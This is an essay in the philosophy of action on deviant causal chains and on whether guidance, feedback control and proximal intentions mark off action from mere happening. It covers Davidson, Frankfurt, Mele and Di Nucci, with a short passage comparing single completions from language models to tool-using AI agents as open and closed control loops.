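# Guidance, Feedback Control and Proximal Intentions as Conditions on Action, and Whether AI Agents Meet Them

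## Actions, accidents and control loops

Telling what a person does from what merely happens to them is a central subject of the philosophy of action. Philosophers have proposed guidance, feedback control and proximal intention as conditions for drawing this distinction, to repair a gap in the most widely accepted theory of action. All three apply while a movement is under way. Roughly, guidance requires that the person can adjust the movement, feedback control requires that they receive information about how it is turning out, and proximal intention requires that they have an intention to act now that keeps it going. These conditions also bear on AI systems, some of which issue commands, read the results and try again, while others produce their whole output in one go.

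An arm can rise because its owner raises it, because a muscle goes into spasm, or because somebody else lifts it. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains of my raising my arm if one takes away the fact that the arm goes up, a question Baker (2005) discussed on the website AskPhilosophers. Watching the movement more closely does not show whether it is an action. *Philosophical Theories of Action*, a set of lecture notes from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, describes two falls down a flight of stairs. You trip and fall, and Buster, who has seen the sympathy you get, expertly throws himself down after you. His fall looks like another accident, but it is an action. Ordinary verbs do not settle the matter either, since people also "do" things like cough, sneeze and thrash about in a seizure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* points out, and they are usually passive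 when they do.

### The causal theory and the accidents that fit it

Donald Davidson gave the standard account of what makes a movement an action in his 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". On this account, a movement is an action when the agent's own mental states both make sense of it and cause it. These states are typically a desire for some outcome and a belief that the movement will help bring it about. Later versions of this causal theory of action give the causal role to an intention. *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson with making the theory the dominant view at a time when many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes.

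People often have more reasons for an action than they act on. A party guest may have a headache and a dull host, both good reasons for going home, but leave only because of the headache. On Davidson's view, the headache is the reason she acted on because it caused her to leave. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he thought that nothing other than causation could account for the difference between the two reasons.

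Davidson also had to account for things people do by mistake. If I empty my cup on purpose, thinking it holds tea when it holds coffee, then spilling the coffee is my action, even though I did not mean to spill coffee. If you jog my hand and the coffee spills, the spill is not my action. His rule was that an event is my action if I did it intentionally under some description. The first spill can be described as "emptying the cup", which I did intentionally, but the second has no such description.

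In 1973 Davidson described a problem case for the causal theory. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. This belief and desire so unnerve him that his grip loosens. They gave him a reason to let go and caused him to do so, but he never chose to let go and did not do it intentionally.

The climber case can't be dismissed on the ground that he had only a desire and no intention, because the same problem arises with intentions. In a 1992 case from Alfred Mele, retold in Shepherd's *The Contours of Control*, a philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator. The intention upsets him, and his hand shakes uncontrollably and knocks the glass over. His intention has caused exactly the result he intended. Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* changes the climber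 case in the same way, so that the climber forms the intention to drop his partner now and his hands fail him a moment later.

The causal chain can also go astray after the agent has acted. In a case that Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a gunman shoots at someone he means to kill and misses. The shot startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman wanted this death and caused it, but he did not kill his victim intentionally.

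Philosophers call such a route a deviant causal chain, in which the intention causes what the agent intended, but so oddly that the agent did not do it intentionally. In basic deviance, the oddity lies between the mental state and the agent's own movement, as with the climber and the glass. In consequential deviance, which Keil, following John Bishop, calls "nonbasic", it lies between the movement and its intended result, as with the pigs. By Davidson's rule about descriptions, the gunman acted, since he intentionally aimed and pulled the trigger. The climber did not act when his grip loosened, because that was intentional under no description.

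The difference between the two does not depend on whether the odd events happen inside or outside the agent's body. Keil quotes Ralf Stoecker's example of a man who tries to cure his nausea by injecting a substance that is in fact useless. He handles the needle so clumsily that the pain makes him vomit, and the vomiting settles his stomach. Everything odd here happens inside his body, but it happens after he has done something on purpose, so the case belongs with the pigs. Small changes in how a case is told can also move it from one kind to the other. In Roderick Chisholm's 1966 story, a nephew who wants his uncle dead runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Keil tells it as the story of a reckless driver and counts the driving as a clear case of intentional action. In the textbook chapter *Deviant causal chains and causal processes* (2005), the murderous desire itself agitates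 the nephew until he loses control of the car, which makes him look much more like the climber. The two versions differ in the point at which the driver stops being in control of what happens.

### Why "in the right way" is hard to spell out

The obvious repair is to add that the mental states must cause the movement in the right way. Davidson added this phrase but wrote that he despaired of "spelling out" how attitudes must cause an action. His reason was that conditions complete enough to exclude every accident would give us a law without exceptions, stating that whenever certain beliefs and desires cause behaviour in a certain way, there is an intentional action of a certain type. He had argued on other grounds that no such laws connect beliefs and desires to behaviour. We ascribe beliefs and desires to people by making sense of them as a whole, under standards of what it is reasonable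 to think and want, and he held that nothing interpreted this way falls under such laws.

Keil calls this "Davidson's defeatism" and defends it, though his own explanation starts from the everyday observation that hardly anything happens exactly as we plan it. Plans, like novels, leave blanks. Flaubert does not tell us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so there is no answer. The gunman's plan likewise included nothing about pigs, so the pigs do not contradict it. Nor would a physicist find anything wrong, since the startled herd obeys the same laws as a bullet that hits its target. And many unplanned details do not stop an action from being intentional. If a footballer shoots and the goalkeeper slightly deflects the ball with his hand but it still goes in, the footballer has scored intentionally, although he did not foresee the deflection.

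Keil argues that only hindsight can tell what the deviant cases deviate from. Once the pigs have intervened, the gunman can fill in what his intention left open and say that he did not mean it like that. To keep him from saying whatever suits him, Keil borrows a test from Christoph Lumer, which asks whether the agent would have gone ahead in the same way had he known of the complication beforehand. The footballer would have, but the gunman presumably would not. Keil stresses that the test does not help the causal theory, because a cause has to exist before its effect and the specified intention arrives only afterwards. The test also seems unreliable for an agent who does not care about the route. A gunman who would willingly have fired at nothing in particular, had he known what the pigs would do, passes the test, but it still sounds wrong to say that he intentionally killed the man by missing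 him.

Keil's case is strong against a definition meant to have no exceptions, but weaker against more modest aims. A condition might explain the difference between the climber and a murderer who opens his hand, even if it does not cover every conceivable accident, and Keil allows that basic deviance may be the tractable part. Many in the debate, including Davidson, think the case of the climber is harder than the case of the pigs, but Keil thinks the reverse. A physiologist could perhaps find something wrong in how the climber's nerves act on his hands, whereas the gunman's body works properly and the deviance occurs outside it. The conditions discussed here mainly address the case of the climber.

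Bishop requires all of them to explain control without presupposing agency, and Keil agrees. A causal theorist sets out to explain action in terms of ordinary causes, but an agent's control looks like one more thing that the agent does. Saying that the climber lost control of his hands, without analysing control further, therefore assumes what the theory was meant to explain. The problem was still open in 2025, when Chen asked in *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?* whether motor representations could solve it.

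### Open and closed loops

Keil notes that when something unforeseen interrupts a plan, one of three things can happen. The plan may fail, the agent may adjust and still reach the goal, or the goal may come about without any adjustment. Only in the third case is there a deviant chain. Skilled movement consists largely of adjusting, and engineers can describe this process without referring to an agent.

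Suppose that a hand is moving towards a glass and somebody knocks it 4 cm off course. In open-loop control, whatever issues the commands has no information about their effects. The remaining commands go out as before, and the hand ends up 4 cm to one side of the glass. In closed-loop control, information about the effects comes back (this is feedback), the system compares it with the goal, and the difference shapes the next command. Write e(t) for the error that is left after t corrections, and k for the fraction of the error that each correction removes. Then

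e(t+1) = (1 − k) e(t)

With k = 0.5, the error falls from 4 cm to 2, 1 and then 0.5 cm, and after six corrections it is below a millimetre. With no feedback, k is 0 and the error stays at 4 cm however long the movement lasts. With k = 1, a single correction removes the whole error.

Stronger correction is not always better. With k = 1.5 the hand overshoots each time, and the error runs 4, −2, 1, −0.5, where the minus sign means that the hand is on the other side of the target. Above k = 2 each correction increases the error, so with k = 2.5 it runs 4, −6, 9. A system can therefore have feedback and still be out of control. The formula gives the error after each correction, not after each second, so a movement that ends before the first correction arrives keeps its 4 cm error whatever the value of k.

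If nobody knocks the hand, both kinds of control can take it along the same path to the same glass, so an observer who sees only the success cannot tell which kind produced it. To find out, one has to run a perturbation test, which means disturbing the movement part-way and watching what follows. This test suits the accidents well, because they are puzzling in that the result looks right. If the glass had stood 4 cm further to the left, a man knocking it over on purpose would have moved his hand further to the left, while the shaking hand would have stayed where it was.

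Control does not require feedback on Shepherd's account, which measures an agent's control by how often the agent would succeed if the circumstances varied. In one of his examples, Frankie, a hopeless baseball player, tries to hit a home run by shutting his eyes and swinging hard. He hits the first of his life, but would very probably have missed if the pitch had come in an inch higher. In another, Bill throws darts at a bullseye in 100 varied circumstances. He hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times, and each of these rates measures his control at one level of precision. The measure does not require Bill to correct anything during the throw, and he cannot correct the dart's path once it has left his hand. Practice can make this kind of open-loop action reliable, at least while conditions stay within the range in which the agent practised.

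A thermostat also satisfies the formula, in a loose sense, but nobody thinks it acts intentionally, so feedback can be at most one ingredient of action. Its advantage over "control" is that we can explain it without mentioning an agent, as Bishop demands.

The same vocabulary applies to language models, the programs behind current chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to continue the text they are given. A completion is the text a model produces from one prompt. The model receives nothing from outside while producing it, so the process is an open loop with respect to the world outside the text. If someone asks for a program that sorts a list of names, the completion is the program as written, before anyone has run it to see whether it works.

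A tool loop is a cycle in which the model issues a command to other software, reads the result and decides on the next command. For example, the model can run the sorting program, read that line 12 caused an error, rewrite line 12 and run the program again. The loop is closed only if the result affects the next command. A model that reads the error message and repeats the same command receives feedback but doesn't use it, so its k is 0.

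The scaffold is the ordinary program around the model that runs its commands, returns the results and decides when to stop. The model learns about the effects of its commands only through the scaffold, so correction in a tool loop depends on both. "AI agent" usually means a model and a scaffold running such a loop.

Harry Frankfurt requires that the agent guide the movement while it is under way. Mele requires that an intention to act now start, sustain and guide it. Bishop requires that feedback about it return to the agent. All three look for something the climber and the shaking philosopher lack during the movement, whereas Davidson originally looked only at what came before it. Is correction during the act what the accidents lack, and if so, which AI systems have it?

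## Frankfurt's condition: guidance while the movement is under way

Five years after Davidson described the climber, Harry Frankfurt proposed a different starting point in "The Problem of Action" (1978). He held that a person acts when a movement is under her guidance while it is happening, whatever caused it beforehand.

### Why Frankfurt set causes aside

Frankfurt rejected the causal theory partly because of the deviant cases, but he also had a more general reason. On the causal theory, an arm that somebody raises and an arm that jerks upwards in a spasm may be exactly alike while they are moving, and differ only in what came before. Frankfurt found this implausible, partly because of what it implies about self-knowledge. Carter (2023) explains in *The Coast is Not Clear* that people could then not know, from their awareness of what is happening at the time, that they are acting. They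 would have to know it from their understanding of how the movement came about. A woman stirring soup does not seem to need that understanding to be sure that she is stirring.

Frankfurt also objected that the theory's conditions can stop holding as soon as the agent begins to move. If a desire to wave starts my arm moving and then vanishes, I have met Davidson's original conditions, even if I have no further connection with the movement. This objection applies only to theories in which mental states trigger a movement and then play no further part. Mele replied in *Passive Action*, a chapter of Holmström-Hintikka and Tuomela's *Contemporary Action Theory* (1997), that several causal theorists, himself included, also require a mental state to sustain and guide the movement until it ends. Most of the later dispute is about whether guidance replaces mental causes or is one of the things they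 do.

### Purposive movement

Frankfurt first explains what makes a movement purposive, which includes much more than actions, and then explains what makes a purposive movement someone's action.

A purposive movement is open to adjustments that compensate for anything that would otherwise interfere with it. If somebody knocks aside a hand reaching for a glass, for example, the hand turns back towards the glass. A boulder rolling down a hill doesn't meet this requirement, because when it hits a tree stump, it stops or changes direction and nothing corrects its course.

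Frankfurt also requires that whatever explains the disturbance should not explain the adjustments as well. Imagine an empty raft drifting down a river. An eddy pushes it towards the left bank and then carries it back to midstream. The raft may look steered, but the eddy explains both the swerve and the return. Now suppose the raft has a rudder that turns automatically whenever the raft leaves midstream. The eddy still explains the swerve, but the rudder explains the return, and it would also have corrected for a gust of wind. Frankfurt says that such behaviour is under the guidance of "an independent causal mechanism", whose readiness to adjust tends to ensure that the behaviour achieves its end.

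The definition may still be too broad. If I flick a marble up the side of a bowl, gravity and the shape of the bowl bring it back to the bottom, and neither caused the flick. Taken literally, the definition makes the marble's return purposive, which few people would accept. One could reply that a bowl is not a mechanism, but then "mechanism" would need its own definition.

Frankfurt's example of a purposive movement that is not an action is the widening of a person's pupils when the light fades. The pupils widen further if it gets darker and narrow again if the light returns. The cause of the dimming (say, the sunset) does not operate the iris. So the movement meets both requirements, but nobody would say that the person widens her pupils in the way that she opens her hand. A mechanism inside her guides the movement, rather than the person herself. Frankfurt therefore counts a movement as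 an action only if the agent herself guides it.

### The spider

Frankfurt thought the same contrast exists in creatures much simpler than us. In Buehler's example from *Guidance of Visual Attention*, a jumping spider guides the movements of its legs as it walks towards its prey. But if it touches a toxic substance, its legs contract in a startle reaction, which it does not guide.

Frankfurt used this contrast to argue against explaining action by intention. The lecture slides *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* reconstruct his reasoning as follows. The contrast between acting and mere happening is the same in a spider's life as in ours. Spiders do not have intentions or deliberate, so intention cannot explain the contrast in them. Since our contrast is the same, intention cannot explain it either.

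Both premises about the spider are open to doubt. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* asks whether we are sure that spiders lack intentions, and refers to research on how spiders think. The contrast may also differ somewhat between spiders and people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes the spider's walk as purposeful activity, a separate level from intentional action. A causal theorist could reply that intention marks off only intentional action, but would then need a different account of what the spider does. Even if the argument works, it rules out only intentions, not mental causes in general. A spider that sees its prey may well have a simpler kind of mental state that represents where it is going.

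### Readiness without adjustment

The best-known case in the paper is a driver whose car is coasting downhill by gravity alone. He is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never touches the wheel or the brake. Frankfurt holds that the car's movement is still under the driver's guidance, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so more or less effectively. Similarly, a bodily movement can be purposive even if the mechanisms that would correct it are never triggered. It is purposive because they would have corrected it if something had threatened its success.

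So Frankfurt requires the agent to be ready and able to intervene, but not to actually intervene. A hand that reaches smoothly, with no error, can meet this condition as long as an error would have shrunk if one had occurred.

Di Nucci (2013) argues in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* that a condition of this kind avoids the circle that Bishop and Keil warn against, because it defines action in terms of a driver's readiness to intervene, and a driver who is merely able to intervene need not be doing anything.

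Counting readiness to intervene as guidance raises a problem, however. Suppose a second driver has fainted while his car rolls down the same hill at the same speed as the contented driver's. The two cars move in exactly the same way, but only the contented driver is coasting in Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt objected that the causal theory makes actions and mere happenings alike in themselves, and on his own account the two descents are also alike in themselves. He can reply that an action is a complex event, made up of the movement and whatever constitutes the agent's guidance of it. The difference then lies within the action and is present while the movement is under way, though it lies in a capacity that the driver never uses.

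### The climber again

Frankfurt's account correctly implies that the loosening of the climber's grip is not an action, since nothing in him would correct it if it went wrong and he could not stop it if he wanted to. If the rope snagged on his glove as his grip loosened, it would stay caught, whereas a murderer who had decided to drop his partner would shake the glove loose. If each man changed his mind halfway, the murderer could close his hand again, but the climber could not, because he has lost control of his fingers.

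Di Nucci thinks that lack of control also explains the case of the pigs, since the gunman cannot control what the herd does. He then argues that if control is necessary for action, the causal theory is false, because no list of prior mental causes would be enough. But he cautions that although our intuitions include a requirement of control, this does not prove that a theory must state it separately, since the causal theorist may find a way to secure control through the right kind of causes.

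Because Frankfurt ignores the history of a movement, an accident can become an action partway through. If the climber's grip starts to slip from nerves, and he notices and could tighten it but lets it keep slipping, then by Frankfurt's standard he is now letting go of the rope. This seems right, but a theory based only on how the movement began would not count it as an action.

The claim that readiness to intervene is enough for guidance looks less convincing when somebody else is ready too. In one of Di Nucci's cases, Ian shoots at Jen, and an invisible superhero takes control of the bullet halfway and steers it exactly where Ian meant it to go. Di Nucci concludes that the superhero killed Jen and Ian did not. Now suppose that Ian's aim is good and the superhero only stands by, ready to steer if needed. If readiness is enough for guidance, the superhero guides a bullet he never touches.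 Di Nucci accepts this. He suggests that both have guidance and both intentionally kill Jen, and he points out that the superhero could easily have saved her. But failing to save someone is not obviously the same as killing her. A driving instructor who never uses his second brake pedal is supervising the lesson, and it would be odd to say that he drove the car.

### What makes the guidance the agent's own

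A mechanism inside a person can guide a movement, such as the dilation of her pupils, without her guiding it. Frankfurt says little about what distinguishes the two kinds of guidance, and calling some mechanisms "hers" doesn't explain the difference. Buehler looks for an answer in experimental psychology, and reports that Frankfurt agreed this was reasonable to try because reflection alone had made so little progress.

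Buehler asks when the guidance of a process belongs to the whole individual rather than just to one of her parts. When a woman picks up an apple, her motor system sets how far each finger bends. These settings are goals of a sort, but they belong to her motor system and not to her, so a goal inside her is not enough to make the guidance hers.

His test case is visual attention. A macaque searches some bushes for raspberries, guiding its attention from place to place. Then a bright object at the edge of its view draws its attention without any guidance. Psychologists explain such shifts by two systems, one that responds quickly and almost irresistibly to whatever stands out physically, and another that takes in goals, expectations and memories. Both feed a kind of map that gives each place in the scene a priority, and attention moves to the place with the highest priority.

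Guidance cannot consist in the system that responds to bright objects, since that system produces the shifts that the monkey does not guide. But much of what the other system includes is not guidance either. Soto and colleagues had people hold a red circle in memory while they looked for a green diamond. If a red circle was among the other shapes on the screen, it drew their attention away, and they searched more slowly and less accurately. Their own memory interfered with their search. Buehler reasons that a person's guidance cannot consist in something that interferes with it.

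He is left with what psychologists call the central executive, the system that coordinates information from the different senses and divides up a person's limited capacity for processing and storing it. It switches from one task to another, keeps relevant memories active and suppresses distractions. The experiments that Buehler collects tie each of these jobs to visual search:

- Walther and Fei-Fei (2007) had people alternate between searching a display and reporting the colour of its frame. Performance on the second task suffered only when they had less than 200 milliseconds to switch.
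- Oh and Kim (2004) found that people who had to remember the locations of four squares searched more slowly.
- Lavie and colleagues (2004) found that people who had to produce random numbers or do sums during a search shifted their attention to distractors more often.

In the most directly relevant experiment (Olivers and Eimer 2011), people memorised a colour and then did a search and a memory test. The memorised colour affected their search twice as strongly when they could not predict which task would come first as when they could. According to Olivers and Eimer, people who had to be ready for either task used central resources to keep the colour active as a goal, and not just stored. On this explanation, the same memory can merely disturb a search or help to direct it, depending on whether the central executive gives it resources.

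Buehler concludes that when primates shift their visual attention, guidance consists in control by the central executive. This fits the case of the pupil, which widens without any task-switching, active memory or suppression of distractions. He does not offer this as a definition, because many animals that act may not have a central executive. He conjectures that in those animals some central structure coordinates the creature's capacities. This structure need not be psychological, and he mentions that the membrane of a single-celled organism might count.

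In the discussion published with the paper, a commentator doubted that we understand the central executive any better than we understand guidance. Buehler describes what the system does but leaves open how it does it. But the experiments do more than rename guidance, because they distinguish memories that guide a search from memories that disturb it. I think a mismatch with Frankfurt matters more. The experiments concern resources that people are actually using, while Frankfurt's driver need only be ready to intervene. A driver who watches the road and keeps his destination in mind may meet both standards. A driver lost in a daydream, who would still brake for a child in the road, is guiding the car by Frankfurt's standard, but it is hard to say whether he is by Buehler's.

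Baril (2020), in *A Non-Causal Account of Agential Control*, finds an answer in Frankfurt's other work. Frankfurt argued that people have desires about their own desires, so someone may want a drug and also want not to be moved by that desire. Baril reads this as an account of what makes behaviour the agent's own, and changes it in two main ways. First, Baril requires only a disposition to endorse the behaviour, much as the driver need only be disposed to intervene. If actual endorsement were required, the endorsement would also have to be the agent's own, which would seem to need a further endorsement, and so on. Second, Baril treats endorsement as a matter of dialogue rather than self-reflection, so what people do without such reflection can still count as genuinely human action. This sounds plausible for people, but it is harder to see how it would apply to a spider.

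### Mele's objection

In Passive Action, Mele describes Peter, whose prospective fraternity brothers put him on a sled while he is asleep and push him down a snowy hill. He wakes and decides to lie still and let the sled run, to convince them he slept through it. He is ready to take control if he sees a log in the way, but none appears. Peter seems to be sledding down the hill on purpose while doing nothing, just as Frankfurt's driver is coasting on purpose.

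Mele, who calls the driver Al, denies that such cases are a problem for a causal theory. Frankfurt describes the driver as satisfied with how the car is moving, and Mele argues that nobody can be satisfied with this without some relevant desire or intention. It is also natural to say that Al is coasting because he wants to, for instance to save petrol, and the natural reading of "because" here is causal. If he had not wanted to coast, he would have braked or accelerated.

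Frankfurt could grant all this and still insist that Al's coasting is purposive because he is ready and able to intervene. So Mele removes the readiness and the ability one at a time.

Mele first removes Al's ability to intervene. A mind-reading demon would paralyse Al if he decided to intervene, or even if he gave up his intention to coast. Al does neither, so the demon never acts, and Mele judges that Al is still coasting on purpose although he is not in a position to intervene. Mele then removes Al's readiness to intervene. In this version Al is reckless and has decided to go on coasting whatever happens. He has no intention to intervene under any conditions, and he still coasts on purpose.

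Mele does not think a desire or decision at the start is enough either. If Al decides to coast and becomes paralysed a little later, his decision is one of the causes of the whole descent, but only the part before the paralysis is his action. Mele therefore adds the requirement that an intention keep the action going.

In Mele's last example, Ann is absorbed in a book and has begun to rock gently in her chair without knowing it. Perhaps she would take steps to continue if something got in the way of the rocker. Mele suggests that if she is ready to do this, it may be because she has a desire to rock, which is already keeping her rocking. Facts about what an agent would do can have mental causes, and nothing in Frankfurt's account rules this out.

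The case of reckless Al depends on what being "prepared" to intervene means. Carter distinguishes a thick reading, which requires an intention to intervene if necessary, from a thin one, which requires only the ability to. In Carter's version of the case, Al is coasting towards a cliff and means to go on whatever happens, until he sees his family standing across the road and stamps on the brake. He had been able to brake all along, so on the thin reading he was prepared, and Frankfurt can count even the reckless coasting as an action. But the thin reading turns Frankfurt's two conditions into one, and the demon removes the ability to intervene as well.

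The demon case is awkward for Frankfurt because it resembles a famous example of his own. In 1969 he described Black, who wants Jones to do something and will manipulate Jones's brain if Jones seems about to decide otherwise. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never steps in. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible for what he did, although he could not have done otherwise. It would be strange to hold that Jones acts despite Black's presence but that the demon's presence prevents Al's movement from being an action. Carter avoids the problem by rejecting all cases of this kind, which Frankfurt could not consistently do.

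Di Nucci, in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, argues that Frankfurt's 1969 case and his 1978 account contradict each other. If Black stepped in, Jones would not be guiding what his body did, so by the 1978 account Jones would not be acting and the deed would be Black's. Frankfurt's conclusion about responsibility requires that Jones would have done the same thing whether or not Black stepped in, and by the 1978 account that is false.

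One might instead say that the demon leaves Al's ability to intervene intact and would only prevent him from using it, as padding stops a fragile glass from breaking without making it less fragile. Di Nucci's 2013 paper suggests treating the capacity to intervene as such a disposition. But Mele also describes a car whose brakes, accelerator and steering have failed without Al's knowledge. Everyone agrees that this Al is not performing an action of coasting, although he still knows how to drive. The defender of guidance has to explain why the failed controls take away the relevant ability and the demon does not.

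### Di Nucci's reply

In the last section of the 2013 paper, Di Nucci responds to the objection that guidance needs mental states as causes. He denies that an action needs a mental cause with that particular action as its content, though he does not deny that agents have intentions, or even that intentions may play some causal role.

Di Nucci mainly objects that Mele needs to show that we must credit Al with an intention to coast, but shows only that we can. Al may intend only to get home, and leave the car alone because coasting doesn't interfere with that. He would then have no intention not to coast, but that is not the same as intending to coast, and only an actual mental state can be a cause. Di Nucci adds, following Jing Zhu, that even if Al must have an intention to coast, it does not follow that the intention causes the coasting, since some philosophers hold that reasons explain actions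 without causing them.

He also borrows an argument from Carolina Sartorio about omissions. A bystander sees a child drowning and does not jump in. Sartorio thinks his failure to jump in is better explained by his not forming an intention to do so than by an intention not to. If Al's coasting is likewise an omission to brake or steer, then it results from an intention he lacks, not from one he has. This fits a driver who never thinks of braking, but it fits less well a driver who coasts to save petrol, because he has a reason in mind for letting the car roll.

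Di Nucci argues persuasively that Al need not intend to coast, but he also allows that intervening may require an intention to get home. Mele asked only for "some relevant desire or intention regarding the car's motion", and an intention to drive this car home seems to be one. The remaining dispute is whether such an intention causes anything while the car coasts without trouble. Di Nucci can say that it would have an effect only if Al needed to intervene. Mele can answer that it already makes a difference, because Al would do something else with the car if he gave it up.

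### An arm that somebody else lifts

Another case that causes trouble for guidance without mental causes is a variation on the arm that goes up because somebody else lifts it. Suppose a physiotherapist is raising and lowering my arm, but holds it loosely enough that I can stop her whenever I like. I am prepared to intervene and in a position to do so effectively. By Frankfurt's conditions, as they stand, I am raising my arm, but in fact she is. The thin reading of "prepared" makes this worse, since I could meet the conditions without even paying attention.

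Defenders of guidance have added conditions that might exclude the case. Zhu (2004) requires an intention, but holds that its link to the action is conceptual and not causal, so that the action ceases to exist once the agent gives up the intention. This doesn't help with the arm, because I may intend it to go up and down while the physiotherapist does all the work. In a similar example from Mele, he forms the intention that his breathing continue while he sits thinking, and he could stop it for a while, but if the intention has no effect on his breathing, it does not make the breathing an action. Zhu's condition also fits poorly with his own purpose of accounting for things that people do as an immediate response, such as cheering when their team wins.

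One could instead require that the agent's own motor system produce the movement. This would exclude the physiotherapist, since my motor system is idle while she moves my arm. Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998) had people draw a line to a target while they could see only its trace on a screen. When the experimenters bent the trace slightly, people corrected their hand movements without noticing, and they corrected consciously only when the bias was large. Pacherie (2014) takes such results to suggest that conscious intentions intervene only when necessary, much as Frankfurt's driver does. But the unnoticed corrections made sense only because the person was trying to reach the target. If that aim shaped the corrections throughout, a mental state was causing the movement, and the account has become a version of the causal theory.

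Di Nucci (2011) proposed a condition of knowledge: I do something intentionally only if I could reasonably be expected to know, or find out, that I am doing it. His example is a caller who dials Tom's old number and reaches Tim, because the phone company has reassigned the number overnight. The caller did not intentionally phone Tim, since he could not have been expected to know. But I know that my arm is going up, so this condition does not exclude the physiotherapist either. It also gives the wrong result for ordinary carelessness. A cook who puts salt in the custard instead of sugar could have read the label on the jar, and could have stopped at any moment, but she did not salt the custard intentionally. The person's aim seems to be what matters in both cases, and the guidance theorist hoped to leave aims out.

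Pollard (2006) argued that an agent's habits belong to her own nature because they are part of her history, run without effort and are easier to carry out than to resist. After years of weekly appointments, all of this may also be true of having my arm lifted by someone else. Pollard would say that this is not my habit in the relevant sense, but the theory was supposed to explain what makes a movement mine.

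These failures suggest to some critics that G. E. M. Anscombe had a better way to find the difference within the action itself. On her view (*Intention*, 1957), an agent knows what she is doing and why without having to observe herself. A woman filling a kettle knows that she is filling it in order to make tea. This practical knowledge consists in her grasp of how each step serves the next while she is carrying them out, rather than in a separate, earlier state that sets off the movement. The view accommodates the careless cook because, when an agent goes wrong, it places the mistake in what she does and not in what she believes.

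It also deals with the lifted arm, since I learn that my arm is going up by feeling and seeing it. The climber learns in much the same way that his hands are slipping. But Al knows that he is letting the car roll, and why, even if he is reckless or a demon is waiting, so Mele's two cases are not counterexamples.

Anscombe's view has trouble at the other end of Frankfurt's range of cases. Ann does not know that she is rocking, so on Anscombe's view her rocking is not an intentional action, whereas Frankfurt, as Mele reads him, might well call it purposive. The spider is an even harder case for Anscombe. Buehler objects that lionesses stalk their prey and ants walk home without giving reasons or answering the question "Why?", which Anscombe used to mark off intentional action. Frankfurt wanted one account that would cover both the spider and us. Anscombe's cannot do that, though a defender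 can reply that she was explaining only intentional action, not everything that a creature does.

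## Mele's condition: an intention to act now that starts, sustains and guides

Like Frankfurt, Alfred Mele thinks the difference between acting and mere happening lies in what goes on during the movement. But he thinks the difference is made by an intention, which causes the movement throughout. His *Springs of Action* (2002, first published in 1992) treats intentions as mental states in their own right, not as combinations of beliefs and desires. An intention represents a course of action and also moves the person to carry it out.

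### Intending to act later and intending to act now

A woman who intends on Monday to go to the pub on Tuesday has a distal intention, an intention to do something later. When Tuesday evening comes and she intends to leave for the pub right now, she has a proximal intention. Mele, Nadelhoffer and Khoudary (2021), in *Folk psychology and proximal intentions*, also count intentions to continue something already under way as proximal. A man who thinks of leaving halfway through a film and decides to stay has a proximal intention to keep watching. Mele's condition depends on proximal intentions like this because most actions take time and the intention has to last as long as the action.

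Intending to do something, unlike merely wanting to, involves having settled on doing it. Somebody can want both to catch the 3:10 bus and to dawdle until 3:15 without being irrational, but it would be irrational to intend both. *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present* (Brozzo 2021) uses this example and then describes the roles usually given to distal and proximal intentions. Distal intentions serve planning, because they end deliberation, prompt the person to work out the means, and help her fit her plans together with each other and with other people's. Proximal intentions serve the execution of the plan.

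### One action, three jobs

Mele's 1992 list of the functions of intentions includes planning, but the functions that concern movement are to "initiate and motivationally sustain intentional action, guide and monitor behavior" (quoted in Aguilar 2020, *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance*). For example, when a woman carries a full bowl of soup from the stove to the table, her intention would start her movement, sustain it and guide it.

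For ten minutes, a host has intended to serve the soup when her guests sit down. When they do, she intends to carry it over now, and she sets off. According to Mele, this proximal intention starts her movement by triggering "actional mechanisms" (a phrase he takes from William Alston), meaning whatever in the brain's motor system produces bodily movements. A proximal intention can also fail to start a movement. In *On Not Getting Out of Bed*, Asarnow describes hearing his alarm, forming the intention to get up now, and staying in bed.

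The intention must then sustain the walk. If a guest calls out that nobody is hungry after all, the woman gives up her intention and stops. In sustained causation, the cause keeps working for as long as the effect lasts, as a finger on a doorbell keeps it ringing. John Bishop, who also requires sustained causation, insists that it is not mysterious and that ordinary mechanisms can supply it. Aguilar adds that the capacity to sustain an action explains how people can break it off and resume it. If the phone rings, the woman can put the bowl down, answer, and then carry on with the same action.

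Finally, the intention guides her action. When the soup slops towards the left rim, she levels the bowl, and when she finds a chair in her way, she walks round it. Her intention determines what counts as an error. If she had meant to spill the soup, she might not have needed to level the bowl.

The nervous philosopher's intention to knock over the glass does start the movement in a minimal sense, since his hand would have been still without it. One could reply that it starts the movement in the wrong way, by upsetting him instead of triggering the actional mechanisms. But the motor system also produces the shaking, so this reply needs a way to pick out the right mechanisms, and defining them as the ones that produce actions would be circular. The intention more clearly fails to sustain and guide the movement. His hand would probably go on shaking for a while if the commentator fell silent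 and he dropped his plan, and it would not follow the glass if somebody moved it.

Each part of Mele's condition has a predecessor. John Searle (1983) distinguished a prior intention from an "intention in action", which is present during the movement. He held that people often act without a prior intention but never without an intention in action. Myles Brand (1984) placed an "immediate intention" right before the movement, so that the causal chain would have no gap in which to go astray. Irving Thalberg (1984) required the intention to cause the movement throughout. He took the idea from Frankfurt, who had meant it as a criticism of causal theories.

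### Mele and Moser's definition

In 1994 Mele and Paul Moser included guidance by an intention in a full definition of intentional action. Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, considers it still the most detailed analysis available and the most convincing. In plain words, a person does something intentionally if and only if:

- she does it, and her doing it is an action;
- in doing it she follows, and so is guided by, a plan that is part of one of her intentions;
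- either it comes about in much the way that her evidence made by far the most likely, or the way she does it shows a reliable skill;
- her route to doing it is a predictably reliable one in her circumstances, and it is reliable because she has control over whether she succeeds.

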